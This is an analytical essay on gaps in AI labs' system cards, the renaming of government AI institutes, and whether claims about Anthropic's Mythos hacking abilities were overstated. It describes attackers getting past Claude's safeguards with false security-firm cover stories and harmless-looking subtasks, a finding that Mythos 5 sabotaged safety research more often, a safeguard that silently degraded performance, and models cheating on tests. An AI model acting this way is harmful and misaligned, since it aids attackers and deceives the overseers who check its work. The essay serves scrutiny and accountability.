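Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their findings appear in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. (Their center's name resembles that of the American testing body, but the two are unrelated.)

Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because the company had used its own test software, large amounts of computing power or versions of the model that the public can't use. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. Cost and competition probably explain this more than security does, since it affected the headline results that labs use to advertise their models.

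Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some of the details about contamination that it gave in earlier system cards. Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions during training, which inflates its scores. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

The researchers' most serious criticism was about how Anthropic presented a result it had disclosed. The British AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, Anthropic reported this quietly in the card, under a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers who check only whether a card includes a result will miss this kind of problem.

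They also criticized a safeguard that made Fable 5 perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic soon replaced it with one that passes such requests to an older Opus model. Anthropic's own apps notify users when this happens. The changelog lists even small edits, including the removal of a footnote. If every lab kept a changelog like this, readers could notice when a later version of a card dropped a result.

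### How to judge an omission

A reader who notices that a result is missing can first check whether the lab acknowledged leaving it out, which would show that the omission was deliberate. An unacknowledged gap is more often an oversight or a test that nobody ran, although a lab with something to hide would also prefer not to mention it.

A lab's reason for leaving something out is easier to assess when it is specific. Anthropic, for example, said it plans to drop a DNA-screening test because it doubts the test's value, and other biologists could disagree with that. A label as broad as "legal compliance" is much harder to assess, and labs that would rather stay silent can use it as an excuse, as in the earlier model of disclosure.

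Earlier system cards can help explain why a result is missing. If a lab published the same kind of result a year ago, secrecy law probably didn't forbid it then, so the reader should look for something that has changed, such as a new contract, a much more dangerous model or a test that is no longer informative. The reader should also check whether the lab has redefined its threshold since then.

Comparing rivals' system cards can also help show whether secrecy law explains an omission. If OpenAI and Google publish a hacking score and Anthropic doesn't, American secrecy law is an unlikely explanation, because it applies to all three. If none of them publishes nuclear results, the law is a more likely explanation, but the labs might also have copied one another or decided that the tests weren't worth the effort.

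Finally, the reader can check whether an independent outsider has seen the missing material and is free to comment on it. This is the most informative check for material cut for commercial reasons. It is less useful for material that is legally secret, because the outsider may not have seen it or may not be allowed to discuss it.

It also matters whether the lab withheld only the details or the conclusion too. There may be good reasons to hide the instructions a model wrote for making a weapon, but they don't automatically justify hiding whether the model could write any.

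### How many of the gaps come from security?

The table applies these checks to seven gaps in or behind Anthropic's recent publications.

| What is missing | How readers know | Reason given | Could national security explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An appendix to the February 2026 risk report | The contents page marks it | None on that page | Possibly |
| An incident in the August 2026 risk report | The published review by Claude mentions it | None reported | Possibly |
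| Nuclear weapons in the summary of the June 2026 card | The summary covers other weapons | None in the summary | Quite plausibly |
| Much of the evidence for METR's October 2026 assessment | METR disclosed the redactions | It could speed up other developers | Perhaps in part |
| Some contamination details in the June 2026 card | Simula compared it with earlier cards | None reported | Unlikely |
| Some laborious tests of models that don't advance the frontier | Anthropic said it may skip them | The results would rarely change its assessment | Unlikely |
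| Fuller answers to two criticisms of the August 2026 report | Anthropic acknowledged this | Lack of time | Unlikely |

National security is not documented as the reason for any of the seven gaps. It is a plausible reason for three, and it might have contributed to a fourth if Anthropic was worried about foreign developers as well as American ones. Commercial secrecy explains the fourth gap better and could explain the missing appendix and incident equally well. The last three gaps probably come from limited time, a judgment about which tests were worth running, or an editorial choice.

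These seven are not a representative sample, because they all come from Anthropic, which publishes an unusual amount about its own failures. A lab that wrote shorter reports would give readers fewer gaps to notice. The count also misses any cuts made for security reasons that a lab concealed well. Still, it suggests that readers who find a gap should consider ordinary commercial reasons and haste before they suspect a government order.

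Labs could make such counts much more reliable by using narrower labels. Anthropic could divide "legal compliance" into national security law, export controls and private contracts, and state how many redactions fall under each. An adversary might learn something from this, as Flyorov did from the missing fission papers. But adversaries already know that American agencies test these models for dangerous abilities, so they would probably learn little from a bare count for a whole report.

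## Which dangers labs stress, and how strongly

Even a lab that publishes every test result chooses which dangers to emphasize and how strongly to describe them. The government institutes that test its models may influence that choice, because working with them gives the lab a reason to describe risks in terms officials use. In 2025, the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names.

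### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would study criminal misuse with the Home Office and assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said its work "won't change".

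Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much work on bias. A written answer to the UK Parliament said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had and that Kyle's department dealt with bias itself. The institute's blog partly supports this, since none of the posts AISI lists from before the renaming has bias in its title. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was still "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut the subject from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His concern is reasonable even if little changed at first, because staff will find it harder to take up a subject that a minister has publicly ruled out.

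Since the renaming, UK AISI has continued to work on many other subjects, much of which its new name does not suggest. It has published research on how AI persuades people, whether chatbots misinform voters, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). It has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and helped assemble £27 million for research on preventing misalignment.

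The American change came in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, he cited national security himself when he restricted two of Anthropic's models.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as an office for understanding AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. Renamed CAISI, it became the industry's main contact in the government and took on the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The institute therefore moved toward commerce at least as much as toward security.

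CAISI's mission was also to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It doesn't mention bias, fairness, harm to individual users or loss of control. When the center became CAISSI, NIST kept the mission almost word for word but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported the presidential order behind the new term on September 30. The whole federal government has since adopted the term, though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The second renaming therefore probably reflects a change of vocabulary and is little evidence of which risks the center studies.

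The word "demonstrable" could matter more than either name. Testers can demonstrate that a model writes a working exploit by running the exploit. Demonstrating that a model would deceive its operators given the chance is harder, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognized the test. A strict reader of the mission could leave such risks out until a model caused real harm. But the mission's "such as" leaves room for other risks, and loss of control has not been purely hypothetical since models broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. The center's research blog also has a post about models that cheat on tests, so its staff evidently look beyond foreign hackers and terrorists.

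### What the labs kept

Labs' own documents have not followed the institutes closely. Anthropic dropped its thresholds for nuclear weapons and hacking but has one for misaligned models. If it had rewritten its policy to please security agencies, it would probably have kept the first two and left out the third.

OpenAI moved somewhat closer to the security agencies' list in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle it through other policies. But OpenAI and Anthropic also published results that no security agency had an apparent reason to ask for. In October 2025, responding to public concern about distressed users, OpenAI added mental health results to its GPT-5 documentation, including how the model responds to users who show signs of psychosis or become emotionally dependent on it. Anthropic has long been interested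 in whether its models can suffer, and its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included an assessment of the model's own welfare.

A lab can keep reporting a danger without drawing attention to it, as Anthropic did with the British result on sabotage that Simula's researchers noticed. Labs' launch announcements are also more selective than their system cards. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, it compared the model's hacking ability with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced mainly as a hacking risk. Someone who read only the announcements might conclude that the main danger was an attacker getting hold of a capable model, but the cards also cover models that misbehave without any attacker.

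### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that security framing does harm both by changing which dangers get discussed and by letting AI labs decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Heidy Khlaaf is the nuclear safety specialist who criticized Anthropic's weapons classifier, and Sarah Myers West is her colleague at the AI Now Institute.

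Their model for doing this properly is the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. In Starr's approach, engineers estimate how likely a technology is to hurt people, and the public, through its representatives, decides how much harm it will tolerate in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. This limit is specific enough that people can argue over whether it is too high or too low, and an engineer can check whether a design meets it.

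Engineers have similar measures for individual safety systems. In the strictest class that Khlaaf and West list, a system such as an emergency shutoff may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They contrast this with labs' promises that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which come with no probability or definition of catastrophe. They also object to labs' borrowing of the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They say Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the target, which engineers should be given before they start.

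Khlaaf and West argue that national security serves as an excuse for leaving the public out of decisions about AI risk. If the United States is in an arms race with China, any delay looks dangerous, and labs can present fast adoption as defense. Khlaaf and West think this could weaken the military itself. A lab's tests might show that a model is good at many general tasks, but an officer who uses it to choose targets needs to know how reliably it does that. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no general test for all vehicles. Company secrecy and military classification make it harder for outsiders to see the gap between what labs test and what the military needs to know.

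Their claim about who sets the thresholds is well supported. Anthropic redefined its own threshold for novel biological weapons, and no legislature approved the change.

Khlaaf and West's claim that security framing caused this is weaker. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, well before its Pentagon agreement and before either institute changed its name. Wanting to sell its product is reason enough for a company to prefer a flexible standard. Khlaaf and West also treat many claims about what models can do by themselves as speculation, a position that was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic also publicly told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is close to what Khlaaf and West wanted labs to admit.

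### What the security label can bring

The best argument for security framing is that it attracts people and resources that civilian testers lack. Only people with clearances could tell Anthropic which questions about nuclear weapons were dangerous. When the British institute announced its new name, it also announced partnerships with the defense laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start and that closer ties with the national security community were the next stage. Ministers may also find it easier to defend spending on threats to the country than on a branch of computer science few voters have heard of.

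The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interprets the partnership with the defense laboratory very differently, as a sign that the British government was turning toward using frontier AI in defense. Both interpretations may be right about the government's intentions. The British institute's publications since then support the more hopeful one, because they include detailed investigations of misaligned models and criticize American labs by name. But nobody can say how much of this work the institute would have done under its old name. Partners from outside the government also contributed to the £27 million.

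The American center has a similar list of security concerns but has published much less about American models. This suggests that the security label matters less than whether testers are free to publish. The British arrangement also does not address Khlaaf and West's main complaint, because the lab still decides whether a danger is acceptable, however well the institute's experts measure it.

### Why someone might exaggerate

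Labs, rivals and officials can all have reasons to make a danger sound worse than it is. For a military buyer, a warning that a model is alarmingly good at hacking is also a reason to buy it. This is one reason to be careful with the risk forecasts that labs promised in their Pentagon contracts. The AI Now Institute notes that Khlaaf called this arrangement a conflict of interest.

Warning about AI's dangers can also protect established companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic in November 2025 of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would eliminate open-source models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Strict rules on releasing models would hurt companies that give their weights away more than companies that keep them private. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had built much of its AI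 strategy on models that anyone could download.

An official who warns of a threat may gain authority to deal with it. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an executive order gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models. The order doesn't show that the agency exaggerated anything, since a real threat would also have justified a larger role.

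Some people in the industry would rather calm officials. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, told a House subcommittee that the newest models' hacking abilities were no "sudden jump" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He still called the risks credible and urged policymakers to prepare for them. Anthropic had called the same abilities a "leap" two months earlier. Labs can benefit from alarm about a model's abilities when they are selling a product, but they can also benefit from calming officials when Congress is considering new rules.

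These motives don't show whether a given warning is true, because a lab can benefit from an accurate warning as well as an inflated one. A warning is inflated only if it goes beyond the evidence, so the way to test it is to look for evidence from people who don't benefit from the warning.

AI labs faced this suspicion long before they had defense contracts. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared wave of misuse hadn't appeared, but OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and admitted it might be wrong, so its warning looks more like an overcautious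 forecast than a false claim about what the model could do.

### How good was Mythos Preview at hacking?

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview with its own exercises soon after the April 2026 announcement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks tests a single skill, so AISI also gave the model a 32-step practice attack on a corporate network, which AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

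The institute also described the test's limits. The practice network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The results showed that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to finish a second exercise, built around industrial equipment.

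A month later, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the corporate exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the institute's six longest tasks, so the tests were no longer hard enough to measure the exact size of the improvement.

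*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests from different organizations, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in these tests, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch also found that several early comparisons had used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners, which is an innocent reason why some people had considered the two models equal.

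Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the model's lead in it is much less clear. Among 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

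Epoch's estimate differs from the testimony to Congress partly because the two rely on different evidence. Meserole's evidence for a steady trend came from a test of ordinary programming and from a series of flaws that AI systems had found since 2024. Neither measures how well a model exploits a flaw, which is where Epoch found the large improvement.

The security company AISLE made the best-known attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results with smaller models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text), recognized the most prominent flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. They did worse on an old OpenBSD flaw, where only one model worked out the whole problem and another declared the code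 secure.

Fort acknowledged that his models had not found the flaws by themselves. This matters because someone who gives a model the section of code that contains a flaw has already done much of the searching. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection, saying that the smaller models also got hints about what to look for.

A reader then suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models on it three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. A model that raises false alarms this often is of little use for searching a large program. Even with false alarms on only 5 percent of 5,000 functions, someone would have to check 250 false alarms to find one real flaw.

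AISLE responded by building a better system around the models, and its *System Over Model* reports that this software found the FreeBSD flaw using small models that weren't told where in the code to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, ran the software on about 50 files with two open models. Both at first seemed to miss the flaw, though a second run complicated that result. AISLE sells a competing security system that works with many companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. But it published its transcripts and added clearbluejar's unflattering test to its article.

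In June, more than a hundred security experts also wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted officials to lift the restrictions on Anthropic, which would be hard to justify if many other models were as capable.

Outside tests confirmed the danger that Anthropic described in Mythos Preview, at least against weakly defended networks. Anthropic gave the impression of a leap in ability, which was justified for exploiting flaws but probably overstated for finding them, since older and cheaper models were already good at that. The warning was also good for Anthropic's business. It brought the company a great deal of publicity, and the company later sold the successor model in a security product. But the British institute, which had no product to sell and chose its own tests, also found a large improvement.

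### The espionage campaign of 2025

Outsiders had much less information when Anthropic warned of a Chinese hacking campaign in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified victims. It confirmed that "a handful" of the attacks had succeeded.

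The attackers tricked Claude by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks, found flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

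How much of the operation people carried out depends heavily on what counts as work. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. By time alone, the person did between 1 and 14 percent of that stage. But that leaves out building the software that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that it was the hardest part of the operation. He called the operation "not fully automatic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

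Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. This made the attack less impressive, and a company that only wanted to frighten readers would have left it out. Other people made the story more alarming as they retold it. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that the hackers used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", although Anthropic had said that they attacked about 30 and got into a handful.

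Critics mainly objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Security companies normally publish indicators of compromise, which are traces an attack leaves, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. Other organizations can search their records for these traces to learn whether they were victims too. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report included no indicators and that existing tools could detect all of the attack's techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and which tasks ordinary tools could have done.

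Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Publishing them might have shown the attackers what Anthropic could see. But that risk can't have been decisive in every such case. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that CISA and agencies in other countries had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

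The evidence against China was also partly secret. Klein said he couldn't reveal everything, but he cited the choice of targets, similarities with earlier Chinese operations, and the fact that the hackers kept office hours and seemed to take a Chinese holiday off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese government hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them. She suggested that they might have wanted the US government to notice.

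Anthropic could also have presented the episode as a failure of Claude's safeguards, since a false cover story was enough to get around them. It explained this in the report but gave the foreign attackers far more prominence, and it ended by arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense". That may well be correct, but it also gives customers a reason to buy Claude.

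The public mostly could not check the danger in this case. The claim that people played little part is somewhat overstated if you count the software they had to build first. Later British tests make it more plausible that a model could do much of what Anthropic described, but they used newer models, so they can't show how much Claude did in September 2025. Companies that received the indicators could have checked more, and one of them could have said publicly whether the evidence supported Anthropic's account.

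### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing. The official said that the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

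The two accounts differ on the skill that separated Mythos Preview from earlier models. Finding a flaw in a system doesn't show that the model broke into it, let alone that it broke into almost all of the systems. The official also didn't say how many systems had flaws or how serious the flaws were. It is unclear whether the testers started Mythos inside the networks, as UK AISI did in its exercises. Classified networks are often cut off from the internet, so the test may have removed an obstacle that an outside attacker would face.

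Warner might have misremembered a briefing or simplified it for a hearing, or Rudd might have used those words. Others repeated the claim with more certainty. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) introduced the quotation under its headline with "NSA chief says", although the public had heard it only from Warner.

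If the official was right, Warner overstated what Mythos had done. But the official was anonymous and the test results are secret, so the public can't be sure the narrower account is accurate. Both accounts agree that Mythos found some flaws in sensitive systems, which is serious in itself.

Anthropic neither made the exaggerated claim nor publicly endorsed it. Secrecy rules may also have kept the company from correcting it, since anyone there who knew the results of a classified test would need permission to discuss them. The claim made Mythos sound powerful, but it did not clearly benefit Anthropic. The Commerce Department restricted the model the next day, although no public evidence connects the two events.

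The agencies could settle much of this without describing any flaws. They could say whether Mythos started inside the networks and whether it broke into any of the systems it tested. An adversary would learn something from the answers, but Warner has already said publicly that the systems were vulnerable.
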